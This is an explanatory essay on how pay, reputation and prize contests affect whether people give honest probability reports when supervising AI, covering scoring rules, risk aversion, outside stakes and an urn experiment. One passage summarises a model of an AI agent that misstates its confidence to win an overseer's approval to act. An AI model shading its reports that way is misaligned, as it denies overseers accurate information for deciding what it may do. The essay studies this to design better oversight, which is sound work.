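# Which incentives elicit honest probability reports from people who supervise AI

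## Who gives probabilities about AI, and what makes a report honest

Suppose an AI company, before releasing a new model, asks one of its researchers how likely it is that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. The researcher knows that if enough colleagues call this likely, the company may have to treat the model as more dangerous, which means extra safety work and possibly limits on its use. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked sixteen of its technical staff a similar question in early 2026.

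The number the researcher writes down is a probability report, a person's stated estimate of how likely an event or claim is. These reports matter more as models improve, because the strongest models now pass many of the automated tests that companies built to rule out danger, and companies need human judgement where those tests no longer suffice. How useful that judgement is depends partly on whether people say what they believe. Pay, concern for their reputation or a dislike of lying might lead them to do so. Researchers have studied how well each of these motives works when a person would also gain from reporting a different number, but mostly outside AI, in laboratory games, prediction markets, economic forecasting and auditing.

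### Company staff, outside evaluators and panels

Company staff judge whether a model crosses a danger threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. At Anthropic, specialist teams write up the evidence, another internal team criticises it, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, decide. The teams that assess the evidence therefore work for the people who make the decision. The thresholds change over time. SiliconANGLE reported that one threshold Anthropic used in 2026 was a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed up the work. Anthropic judged that it had not reached that threshold, but was less confident than before.

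Such judgements often reach the public as words instead of numbers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Nobody can check "low" against events, because nobody has said how often a "low" risk should come true.

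Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are organisations that test or review an AI company's models or safety claims. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research. It grades the main claims on the clarity of the evidence and the strength of the reasoning, and records whether METR agreed. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The company can revise its case in response, and outsiders who cannot see the internal data rely heavily on reviews like this to decide how far to trust that case.

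Panels forecast AI progress and harm for a wider audience. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy specialists who answer five or six questions roughly every month. The organisers picked experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public. Some questions ask for a quantity, such as the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030 (the median expert said 18%). Others ask for a probability, such as the chance that the world in 2030 will look most like the panel's "rapid progress" scenario (the average expert said 23%). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think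 About the Future of AI Research* covers a round on how AI will change AI research, which is close to what the company's researcher has to judge. However, a panel member's forecast has little direct bearing on any particular decision, and no single forecast will delay a product launch.

### Honest, accurate and calibrated

An honest report is one that equals what the person believes. Whether the belief is any good is a separate matter.

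Suppose the researcher believes that the chance of replacement is 5% and writes 5%, but over twenty cases like this one, the model can do the job in eight. The report was honest but far too low. A single case could not have shown this, since an event with a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty. Now suppose a colleague believes 30% but writes 5% to spare the team a delay. This is shading, which means moving a report away from one's belief to gain something. If such events in fact happen 5% of the time, the shaded report is accurate, and an honest report of 30% would have been misleading.

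A probability report is accurate if it is close to what happens. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Calibration is a narrower measure of how well stated probabilities match frequencies. About 20% of the events to which a person gives 20% should happen. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) treats calibration and resolution as components of a good Brier score. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not.

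Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can differ in how well they identify which events will happen. For example, both might forecast the same hundred events, of which twenty happen. One forecaster gives every event a 20% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.16. The other gives 80% to twenty events, of which sixteen happen, and 5% to the remaining eighty, of which four happen, and gets a better score of 0.07. These scores don't measure whether either forecaster was honest.

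A little algebra shows why. Write *r* for the report, *b* for the belief, and *p* for how often events of this kind really happen. Then

*r* − *p* = (*r* − *b*) + (*b* − *p*).

A study of accuracy measures the left-hand side of the equation. Only the first bracket on the right concerns honesty, and the second is sincere error. For the colleague who believed 30% and wrote 5%, the first bracket is −25 points and the second is +25. They sum to zero, so the accuracy record doesn't show that the colleague shaded the report.

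Honest people often give wrong numbers, so a wrong number shouldn't be read as a lie. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that the model Claude Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four. The company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and points to METR research in which developers tended to overestimate how much AI helped them. The employees were estimating a quantity rather than a probability, but people can be sincerely wrong about either.

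The way a question is asked can also affect the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias. In a small example, respondents to the panel's question on work hours saw a starting figure of 2% for current use, taken from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4%. The low figure may have lowered some answers, but those answers would still be honest.

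Self-deception is a difficult case because the belief itself shifts towards what suits the person. Suppose an employee would have said 30% after looking at the evidence as an outsider. Inside the company, the same employee dwells on the model's failures, treats its successes as flukes, and comes to believe and report 10%. This report is honest by the definition above, but it does roughly as much damage as shading would to whoever has to decide about the model.

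A promise of anonymity may help someone who is hiding a belief, but it does nothing for someone who sincerely holds a convenient one. A reward for accuracy is more likely to help the second person, if it comes early enough to affect how they weigh the evidence. The two cases are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest, since a person can choose not to look closely at something while half knowing what they would find.

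### What pulls on a report

A monetary incentive is pay or a prize that depends on the report. The expert panel pays its experts $2,000 for a full year, or $166.67 per survey, regardless of their forecasts. This compensates them for their time and attention but gives them no reason to report one number over another. The organisers also award prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give the honest report the best expected score. But Murphy and colleagues caution that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe.

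A reputational incentive is a gain or loss that comes from how a report affects what others think of the reporter's skill or loyalty. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies survey their researchers on how large a part AI systems play in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a big training run. They warn that researchers could have reputational reasons to understate it, since few people want to look as if they had handed an important decision to a machine. Reputation can also encourage honesty, for instance when a forecaster wants to be known for good calibration, but only if others compare the forecasts with what happened.

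An intrinsic incentive needs no reward from anyone else. For example, an employee filling in an anonymous form about a new model might give a probability of 30% because writing 5% would feel like lying, even though there is no prize and no manager can trace the answer. Wanting to be right is also an intrinsic motive, but it gives the employee a reason to think harder as well as to be candid.

The outside stake works against all of these. It is anything the reporter gains or loses from what others do because of the report, apart from any reward for accuracy. The employee may own shares in the company, may have spent a year on the model, or may have to do the extra safety work if the answer is "likely". A stake can also favour a high number, since someone who wants the company to slow down gains from overstating the danger.

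Outside evaluators also have a stake, because they need companies to keep giving them access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment, Anthropic held a general right to veto publication, but it did not use the veto and made no redactions. A stake is a reason to check whether someone shaded their report, but it doesn't prove that they did. The size of the stake relative to the reward for accuracy also matters. A prize of a few hundred dollars for accuracy seems unlikely to have much effect on someone whose savings depend on the company's next release.

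### How studies detect misreporting

Honesty is hard to check because nobody else can see what the person reporting a probability believes. Outcomes are limited evidence, because they don't distinguish deliberate shading from sincere error, and they arrive late or not at all. For example, a person might be asked whether a model *could* replace a junior researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. If nobody makes those improvements, there is no event to compare with the answer. Researchers therefore infer honesty indirectly.

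The clearest way to test whether people report honestly is to give them a known probability. An experimenter shows a participant an urn with 30 red balls out of 100, offers a reward that depends on what others will conclude from the report, and asks for the chance of drawing red. A participant who understands the task and answers 5% is shading the report, because they have no reason to believe anything but 30%. The test is less realistic than supervising AI, since nobody can tell an AI company's staff the true probability that a model is dangerous. Someone who reports the urn honestly might well round down a vague hunch about a model, where both they and others would find the shading harder to notice.

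Comparing signed with anonymous reports is closer to real working conditions. The researcher randomly assigns similar people to answer with or without their names. Suppose that the anonymous group averages 30% and the signed group 18%. The 12-point gap is an estimate of how much signing changes the answers, but it cannot identify which individuals shaded their answers. METR raised a related worry that company staff might feel more pressure to give low-risk answers in a direct conversation than on a form. In a group of sixteen, colleagues may guess who wrote what even when reports are anonymous. Anonymous employees also still own the same shares, so the comparison can detect fear of an audience but entirely miss the effect of an outside stake like this.

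When a report concerns something that already exists, someone else can independently measure it again, which is called a back-check. AI companies have begun to do something similar, though less independent. In the first weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, several claims circulated that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. It also acknowledged that it had concentrated on positive claims, and a check that looks mainly for overstatement tends to miss understatement. A back-check measures how far a report is from the facts, but showing that the reporter shaded it requires further evidence, such as errors that run in the direction that benefits the reporter.

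Comparing groups with different stakes can help detect shading. If people who gain from a low number give lower numbers than people who gain nothing, and both have seen the same evidence, shading or self-deception is a plausible reason. In AI, it is hard to find groups that have seen the same evidence. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between industry employees and the other experts on their panel. This does not establish that the industry employees did not shade, because differences in evidence could have offset the effect of shading.

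That conclusion would go too far, because the people with the largest stakes were the least likely to answer. People at the leading AI companies made up 18% of those the organisers invited but only 8% of those who answered. Reweighting the answers cannot recover what the nonrespondents would have said.

The same study reports that leaders of the top AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, far earlier than most of the panel did. These leaders profit from excitement about their products, but they also see unreleased models that the panel does not, and either could explain the gap.

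Prediction markets offer further but indirect evidence about honest reporting. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, and observers read a price of 20 cents as a probability of about 20%. If events priced at 20 cents happen a fifth of the time, the market is well calibrated, but some traders may still not have acted on their honest beliefs. They may have traded to push the price towards a number that suited them, while others made money by pushing it back. A market full of sincere but badly informed traders can also be wrong for months. Comparisons of real-money and play-money markets are therefore evidence about how well money draws out and combines information, and only indirectly about whether it makes any particular person honest.

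## What theory predicts for pay, reputation and prizes

A company could reward its staff for accuracy, as a prediction market rewards traders, by paying for each probability report once the outcome is clear. However, the most obvious payment formula rewards dishonesty. Under that formula, a researcher might receive $100, minus $1 for every percentage point between the report and the outcome, which counts as 100% if the event happens and 0% if it doesn't. A researcher who believes the chance is 20% and reports 20% can expect $68. Reporting 0% instead raises the expected payment to $80, because it gives an 80% chance of receiving the full $100 and a 20% chance of receiving nothing. Anyone who believes the event is less likely than not maximizes their expected payment by reporting 0%.

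### Why squaring the error works

The Brier score avoids this problem by squaring the error. Let the payment be *A*[1 − (*r* − *x*)²], where *A* is the largest possible payment and *x* is the outcome, 1 or 0. As before, *r* is the report and *b* is the belief. With probability *b* the event happens and the squared error is (1 − *r*)². With probability 1 − *b* it does not happen and the squared error is *r*². So

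expected payment = *A*[1 − *b*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *b*)*r*²].

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

expected payment = *A*[1 − *b*(1 − *b*)] − *A*(*r* − *b*)².

The reporter can't change the first term, which depends only on the belief. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* equals *b*. The honest report therefore has the highest expected payment, which makes this a proper scoring rule. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace such rules to meteorologists in the 1950s and note that there are infinitely many. Another well-known one, the logarithmic rule, sets no limit on how much a reporter can lose for a confident mistake, so a company using it could not promise its staff that they would never owe money.

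The penalty term is also small, so the incentive is weak. With *A* = $100, a researcher who believes 20% and reports 20% expects $84. Reporting 10% instead lowers the expected payment to $83, so halving the reported probability of a danger costs the researcher one dollar. A five-point misreport costs 25 cents. This might be enough for someone who has no other reason to prefer one number over another, but a very small competing incentive would outweigh it.

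### Risk aversion and payment by lottery

The derivation assumes that the reporter cares only about the average payment, but many people would accept a lower average to avoid the risk of a low payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how this undermines the Brier payment, using the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an average of $81.25. A report of 50% pays $75 whatever happens, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will report 50%.

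Milder risk aversion distorts reports less. Someone with square-root utility values a payment at its square root, so $100 is worth only twice as much to them as $25. If they believe an event has a 75% chance, their best report is about 69%, which pays roughly $91 if the event happens and $52 if it doesn't, a narrower gap than an honest report would give. Risk aversion always moves the best report towards 50%, so it raises reports for unlikely events. With the same preferences, someone who believes a danger has a 10% chance does best to report about 17%, and someone who believes 1% does best to report nearly 4%. Risk aversion would therefore lead staff at an AI company to overstate rare dangers, whereas most people worry that they will understate them.

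However, these figures assume the person has no other money. Someone with ordinary savings has little reason to fear a $50 swing and should report almost honestly. The distortion becomes serious when the payments are large, but as explained below, only large payments can outweigh a serious outside stake.

A company that knew exactly how its staff valued money could correct for this. It could pay the person with square-root utility $100 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²]². The square root of that payment is proportional to the ordinary Brier payment, so the person again does best by reporting honestly. Liu and Saona build on earlier work that used this method, and describe every proper rule for people whose risk aversion has a known strength and follows a particular formula (exponential utility).

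They also prove that no fixed schedule of cash payments can do much without that knowledge. A rule that makes honesty optimal for these people, however risk-averse they are, must either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome the reporter called more likely happens and a lower fixed amount if it doesn't. This leaves aside special treatment of reports of exactly 0% or 100%. The second kind of rule shows only which side of 50% a belief is on, so a researcher who thinks the chance of disaster is 2% and a colleague who thinks it is 40% would have no reason to give different answers.

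*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gets around this limit by paying in chances of a prize. The reporter states a probability. Once the outcome is known, the organiser computes the squared error and draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the error is smaller than the random number, the reporter wins a fixed prize, say $100. Otherwise they get a smaller prize or nothing.

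A squared error of 0.04 gives a 96% chance of winning, because the random number exceeds 0.04 that often. In general, the chance of winning is one minus the squared error, so the earlier algebra still applies, with chances in place of dollars. The analyst who believes 75% has an 81.25% chance of the prize after an honest report and a 75% chance after reporting 50%. The analyst can no longer choose a safe middle payment, because only two payments are possible. Anyone who prefers the larger one should want the best chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk.

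The rule depends on the random draw being independent of the outcome and on the reporter understanding how the report affects the odds. Laboratory tests have produced mixed results on whether people respond to lotteries in this way. The incentive to avoid small misreports is also as weak as before. With a $100 prize, reporting 10% while believing 20% lowers the chance of winning from 84% to 83%.

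Forming a belief takes work, and a proper rule may not pay enough to justify it. Suppose a researcher starts at 50% and could spend a day on tests that would move the belief to either 25% or 75%. Under the $100 Brier payment, the tests raise the expected payment from $75 to $81.25, so a day's work earns $6.25. Liu and Saona look for rules that reward this work more within a fixed budget. In their example with these same beliefs, the better rule pays the full amount if the report is on the right side of 50% and nothing if it is on the wrong side. A researcher who cares only about the average payment would then gain $25 from doing the tests. But the rule pays the same for a report of 51% as for one of 99%, so a company that wants its staff to investigate may have to accept less precise reports.

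### When the report decides something

A researcher at an AI company usually has more at stake than a forecasting bonus. Suppose the company will release a model without extra safeguards if the reported risk of serious harm is at most 10%. The researcher believes the risk is 20%, but would gain *V* from the release through shares, promotion or avoided work.

A researcher who believes the probability is 20% but reports 10% gains *V* and loses *A*(0.20 − 0.10)², or *A*/100, in expected accuracy pay. So the researcher will report 10% unless *A* exceeds 100*V*. If the release is worth $10,000, *A* has to exceed $1 million, and the company would expect to pay around $840,000 for one honest report.

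The closer the true belief is to the cutoff, the more it costs to keep the report honest:

| Belief about the risk | Distance from the 10% cutoff | *A* needed against a $10,000 stake |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 points | $25 million |
| 15% | 5 points | $4 million |
| 20% | 10 points | $1 million |
| 30% | 20 points | $250,000 |
| 50% | 40 points | $62,500 |

The small lies near the cutoff do less damage than the large ones, but at realistic payments the large ones also cost little. With *A* = $1,000, someone certain of disaster would lose $810 by reporting 10% and gain $10,000.

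These figures assume that one report settles the decision. If sixteen people report and each has a one in ten chance of changing the decision, each person's expected stake is $1,000, and the payment needed at a belief of 20% falls to $100,000 each. That is still far more than any company is likely to pay for a survey answer. The binarized rule does no better, because it protects against risk aversion but doesn't remove the outside stake.

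A slightly different problem arises when the reporter gains or loses from the event itself. An employee whose shares would collapse after a disaster would have more use for an extra $100 then than otherwise, and so might overstate the risk as a kind of insurance. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their method fails when the reporter has such a stake and the organiser can't observe it. They cite a proof that every other scoring rule fails too, unless the organiser knows exactly how the reporter values money.

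### A stricter cutoff

If the company can't make shading unprofitable, it might be able to predict the shading and adjust for it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows how. It models an AI agent that reports how confident it is that an action will succeed, and an overseer who uses the report both to score the agent and to decide whether to let it act. The same mathematics applies to a person who weighs accuracy pay against the value of approval.

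When an overseer's only tools are a proper score and an approval rule, honest reporting is best for everyone only if every report has the same chance of approval. An overseer who uses the reports to tell good cases from bad ones therefore gives some people a reason to misreport.

The company can correct for this by setting the official cutoff below the one it actually cares about. When the result is adapted to reports of danger and the Brier score is used, the cutoff should drop by the square root of *V*/*A*. If *A* = $400 and *V* = $1, the square root is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A company that wants to approve only if the researcher believes the risk is 10% or less should therefore approve only reports of 5% or less.

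Someone who believes 12% would lose $1.96 in accuracy pay by reporting 5%, which is more than the $1 that approval is worth to them, so they report 12% and don't pass. Someone who believes 8% would lose only 36 cents, so they report 5% and pass. At 10% the loss is $1, so the two options are equally good. Someone who believes 3% reports honestly and passes. The company therefore approves the same people it would approve if it knew their beliefs, and it doesn't need to know how common each belief is.

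But everyone who believes between 5% and 10% reports 5%, so the reports remain distorted. This does no harm if the company uses the number only to say yes or no, but it matters if an insurer uses it to set a premium, a regulator reads it as an estimate of the danger, or someone averages it with other reports distorted in the same way. Nobody can undo the distortion afterwards, because a report of 5% could have come from any belief in that range.

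The remedy also has to fit between the real cutoff and zero. At a 10% cutoff, *A* must again be at least 100*V*, so a $10,000 stake still requires a $1 million payment. Rarer dangers require much larger payments. At a 1% cutoff, *A* must be at least 10,000*V*, or $100 million for the same stake.

Lovén and Tarkoma discuss two ways to proceed when the stake is too large for a Brier payment, but neither looks practical for staff. The first is the logarithmic rule, whose unlimited penalties always allow a stricter cutoff. With *A* and *V* both at $10,000, that cutoff would be about two in a million, and someone who reported that probability would owe roughly $130,000 if the harm occurred. The second is to approve only sometimes, which makes approval worth less. With *A* = $1,000 and *V* = $10,000, the company would approve only reports of 0%, and would approve those only one time in a thousand.

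Even where the numbers fit, the company has to know *V*. Suppose it sets the 5% cutoff for a stake of $1, but the researcher actually stands to gain $4. Then anyone who believes less than 15% will report 5% and pass. The opposite error penalises honesty, because a researcher who hates lying, believes 8% and says 8% will fail, while a less scrupulous colleague with the same belief passes. Stakes and scruples vary between people, and staff have good reason not to reveal either, so a single cutoff can't be right for everyone. A single cutoff may suit AI agents better, because their developers partly control the relative weight of approval and accuracy in training.

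The theoretical model also covers only one decision, and it assumes the reporter gets a score whatever the company decides. But if the company withholds an AI system, it may never learn whether the system would have caused harm. Some methods, mostly from work on expert panels, can score answers without a known outcome, but they need further assumptions.

Another solution that Lovén and Tarkoma analyse does restore honest reports. The overseer charges the reporter exactly *V* whenever approval follows, which cancels the reporter's stake in the approval. An AI agent with no money can't pay such a charge, and few employees would agree to it. A company could get much the same effect by asking for the report from someone who gains nothing from the approval.

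Repeated reporting could also help, since an overseer who catches someone distorting their reports can stop trusting them. But Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect a distortion grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting a five-point shift would take on the order of 400 cases, and nobody has a record of that many comparable decisions about dangerous AI models.

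### Reputation for skill

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen found that wanting to be known as a good forecaster doesn't necessarily lead an expert to forecast well, even if the expert has no stake in the decision. Reputation therefore can't be relied on to do what pay can't, even though most experts earn far more from a good name than from any scoring rule.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert who receives private information and sends a message. "Cheap talk" means that sending the message takes no money or effort. The audience later sees what happened, compares it with the message, and judges how able the expert is. In the simplest version, the information is a single hint that the event will or won't happen. More able experts get the right hint more often, but nobody, including the expert, knows how able the expert is.

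If the average expert's hint is right 70% of the time, honest reporting can survive only if the event initially had a probability between 30% and 70%. Suppose everyone initially gives a catastrophe a 5% chance. An expert who gets a hint of danger should raise their estimate to about 11%. The expert still thinks there is an 89% chance that nothing will happen, so they are most likely to look able if they say that all is well. Experts who got a reassuring hint say the same thing, so the audience learns nothing from any of them.

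This is worrying for AI because most people think many of the dangers that supervisors ask about are unlikely. But it is an extreme case, since the expert can only choose between two messages. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that when experts receive richer information and can send any message, complete honesty is still impossible except in special cases, although experts often convey some information.

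In their companion paper on economic forecasts, *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show how the pressure works when the report is a number. They assume that everyone starts from the same expectation, for instance that the economy will grow by 2%. If one forecaster has private evidence that points to 4%, and this evidence is as reliable as the shared expectation, the honest forecast is 3%, halfway between the two.

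An audience that expects honesty can infer from a forecast of 3% growth that the forecaster's evidence pointed to 4%. If growth then turns out to be 3%, as the forecaster expects, that evidence will look a full point off. The forecaster would rather seem to have had evidence pointing to 3%, which would lead an honest forecaster to report 2.5%. So the forecaster reports 2.5%, shading towards the consensus to appear better informed.

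Shading a forecast works only on an audience that takes forecasts at face value. Once the audience expects shading, it will correct for it, which gives the forecaster a new reason to adjust. No stable arrangement lets the audience recover the exact evidence, but a vaguer report can last, such as whether the evidence lies above or below 2%. In this example, if the shared expectation and the private evidence are each typically off by one percentage point, the audience would treat every "above" as a forecast of about 2.6%, whether the forecaster's evidence was 2.1% or 4%.

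The theory thus predicts that people will give biased numbers to a trusting audience and imprecise but unbiased reports to a sophisticated one. A company that describes a risk as "low" may be giving the second kind of report, though there are many other reasons to avoid a number, such as legal caution. Experimenters have since tested a version of this game with people in the laboratory.

The pull towards the consensus depends on several assumptions. It can reverse if forecasters know how good they are. Skilled forecasters hold views further from the consensus, so someone who wants to look skilled may exaggerate. The pull disappears if there is no shared expectation, which suggests that honesty may be easier on new questions about AI than on those where everyone knows the usual answer.

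In the most useful exception, the audience commits in advance to rating forecasters only by the size of their errors, which makes an honest forecast best again. For probabilities, publishing a record of Brier scores is one way to make that commitment, as long as employers and clients actually judge by the scores. They may be tempted to look beyond the scores for signs of talent, and the incentive to misreport then returns.

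People also care about seeming loyal or impartial. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) describes a model by the economist Stephen Morris in which an adviser withholds an extreme but true message to avoid seeming biased. Similarly, a safety researcher with a reputation as an alarmist might report 15% while believing 40%. The paper also cites later work in which advisers with long careers ahead are less tempted to distort their advice, because they expect many more chances to show skill and so gain less from any one distortion.

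A recent model gives more reason for optimism about experts who compete for an audience. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), a judge chooses between two speakers who both want to be chosen. One knows the truth and the other knows nothing. The judge has a rough idea of the answer, which is enough to rule out some claims. In the outcome that is best for the judge, the informed speaker tells the truth, and when both claims are plausible, the judge picks the speaker whose claim is more extreme.

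Favouring extreme claims offsets an advantage that the ignorant speaker would otherwise have. Moderate claims are consistent with more of what the judge might know, so an ignorant speaker is safest making a moderate claim. If the judge instead tossed a coin whenever both claims seemed plausible, the ignorant speaker would regain that advantage, and the expert would be tempted to moderate their claims too. Hörner and Onuchic extend the result to speakers who differ less starkly in what they know.

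The model's main application is to people who compare two chatbots' answers, but the model could also describe a government choosing between two outside evaluators. It would not describe an AI company choosing its own evaluator well, unless the company preferred the better-informed evaluator to the more reassuring one.

### Contests with a single winner

Forecasting tournaments often award a prize or title to the contestant with the best score. Even if the score is proper, contestants then care about finishing first rather than about their average score.

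Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 60% chance. If they all report 60%, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of winning the draw for the prize. If one of them reports 61% instead, that report is the closest if the event happens, and it wins outright. That person now has a 60% chance of winning, six times as high as before, even though the change has almost no effect on the report's accuracy.

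The others will notice that they now win only if the event doesn't happen, and that the nine of them must share that chance. One of them might go to 62%, and another to 59%. With a single event, only the highest and lowest reports can win, so an honest report in between has no chance. A contest over many events reduces the pressure to misreport but does not remove it. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball. He modelled both the games and the entries his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

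Ottaviani and Sørensen find that contests over quantities such as growth also push forecasts away from the shared expectation. Most contestants stay near that expectation, so someone who wins with a forecast far from it shares the prize with fewer rivals. The forecaster with a shared expectation of 2% and private evidence of 4% would honestly report 3%. In a large contest where the closest forecast wins, the equilibrium report is about 3.2%. The same person would have reported 2.5% to impress a trusting audience. An audience that understood the contest could work out the private evidence from the 3.2% report, which it can't do from the vague reports that reputational incentives produce.

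This is why the organisers of the expert panel on AI were wary of large prizes for top performers. A better formula for picking the winner won't solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best choice if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a contestant can choose among infinitely many reports, so some false reports must do as well as the true one.

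Their repair is to add chance. Once the outcome is clear, the organiser gives each of *n* contestants a score *S* = 1 − (*r* − *x*)², and draws the winner by lottery with these odds:

chance of winning = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own *S* − average *S* of the others).

Each contestant starts with an equal chance of winning the prize, which rises or falls with how well they did compared with the rest. The chances always add up to one and never fall below zero. Contestants can't affect each other's scores, so they can improve their chances only by raising their own expected score, and an honest report does that. As with the binarized rule, attitudes to risk don't matter because there is only one prize to win or lose.

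In the contest with ten people, reporting 61% now lowers the chance of winning from 10% to 9.999%. This removes the temptation to misreport, but also most of the reward for skill. A contestant who beats the others' average score by 0.05 wins only 10.5% of the time, and nobody can have more than a 20% chance. The contest would therefore be a poor way for organisers to find the best forecaster.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for contests with many events. The organiser runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, luck tends to even out as their number grows, and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty is guaranteed only if learning about one event would not change a contestant's beliefs about the others. Questions about AI rarely meet these conditions. Someone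 who learned that models had passed one difficult test ahead of schedule would probably revise their forecasts for several other tests.

The simpler lottery still works when events are related, but its incentive for honesty weakens as more people enter. With ten contestants and a $10,000 prize, a ten-point misreport on a single question costs about $10 in expected winnings. With 339 contestants, the number of experts on the AI progress panel, the same misreport costs about 30 cents. That might be enough to keep panel members honest when they gain nothing from any particular forecast.

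## Experiments that pay people for accurate probabilities

In theory, the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of a prize, should get an honest report from anyone who would rather win the prize than not. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the rule on people who already knew the right answer. Participants reported that answer less often when they could see exactly how the rule would pay them.

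### The urn experiment

The experimenters recruited 299 undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the student learned the chance that it had picked the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The student first had to report that chance on a slider, with an $8 prize at stake. This required no calculation, so anyone who understood the task and wanted the prize should have repeated the number on the screen.

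The experimenters told all the students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, then split them into five groups of about sixty and varied what else each group learned about the payment. The first group was told nothing more. The second got a short verbal description of how random draws would decide the prize. The third got the description and also saw, as they moved the slider, their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. The fourth had all this plus a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The fifth was also told nothing more at first, but after each round saw the chances of winning that their reports had earned.

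Danz and colleagues call a report false if it differs at all from the chance the student was given:

| What students knew about the payment | False reports | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Verbal description | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Full numbers and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Full numbers | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Feedback after each round, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
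| Feedback after each round, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |

Only 15% of the students with full numbers reported the given chance in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who had just the assurance. *Belief Elicitation*, the 2020 working paper by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, has the same 41.5% and 15%. With full numbers, the false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, which is more than a small slip of the slider.

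Many of them moved towards 50%. When the given chance was not 50%, 28% of reports in the full-numbers group lay between the given chance and 50%, compared with 6% in the group with only the assurance. To see why the numbers might have this effect, suppose a student knows that the chance of red is 80%. Reporting 80% gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% gives 91% and 51%. The lower report reduces the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it can look better to a student who compares only the 5 points lost if the urn is red with the 15 gained if it is blue.

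Several students later wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. That was correct, but when they knew that one urn had an 80% chance, reporting 80% would have given them an 84% chance of the prize. Their choice looks like the caution that the binarized rule should make pointless, yet students who were more risk-averse in a separate test did not misreport more. With the calculator, reports were no longer pulled towards 50%, but some were still false. From these comparisons, Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports to students' failure to combine the two chances, and somewhat more than a third to other features of the payment. The rest would have happened anyway, through confusion or carelessness.

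A simple test of the payments themselves supports the same conclusion. The experimenters offered 162 people a choice among eleven pairs of lottery tickets. These pairs reproduced the payments from the urn experiment, but without any mention of guesses or beliefs. Each person knew the chance that their red ticket would be the one that counted. When this was 20%, half of them chose a pair with more even odds than the best one, and another fifth chose a pair with less even odds, so fewer than a third chose the best pair. Nobody had told these people which choice was best, whereas the students in the urn experiment had been told that accuracy paid. But confusion about what a probability report is seems unlikely to explain the result, since nobody had to make one.

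The effect also appeared when students made harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. When the evidence pointed moderately towards one urn, students given the full numbers answered exactly 50% about 12% of the time, compared with 3% of those given only the assurance. This suggests that the effect does not arise only because repeating a number is so trivial that students look for a trick.

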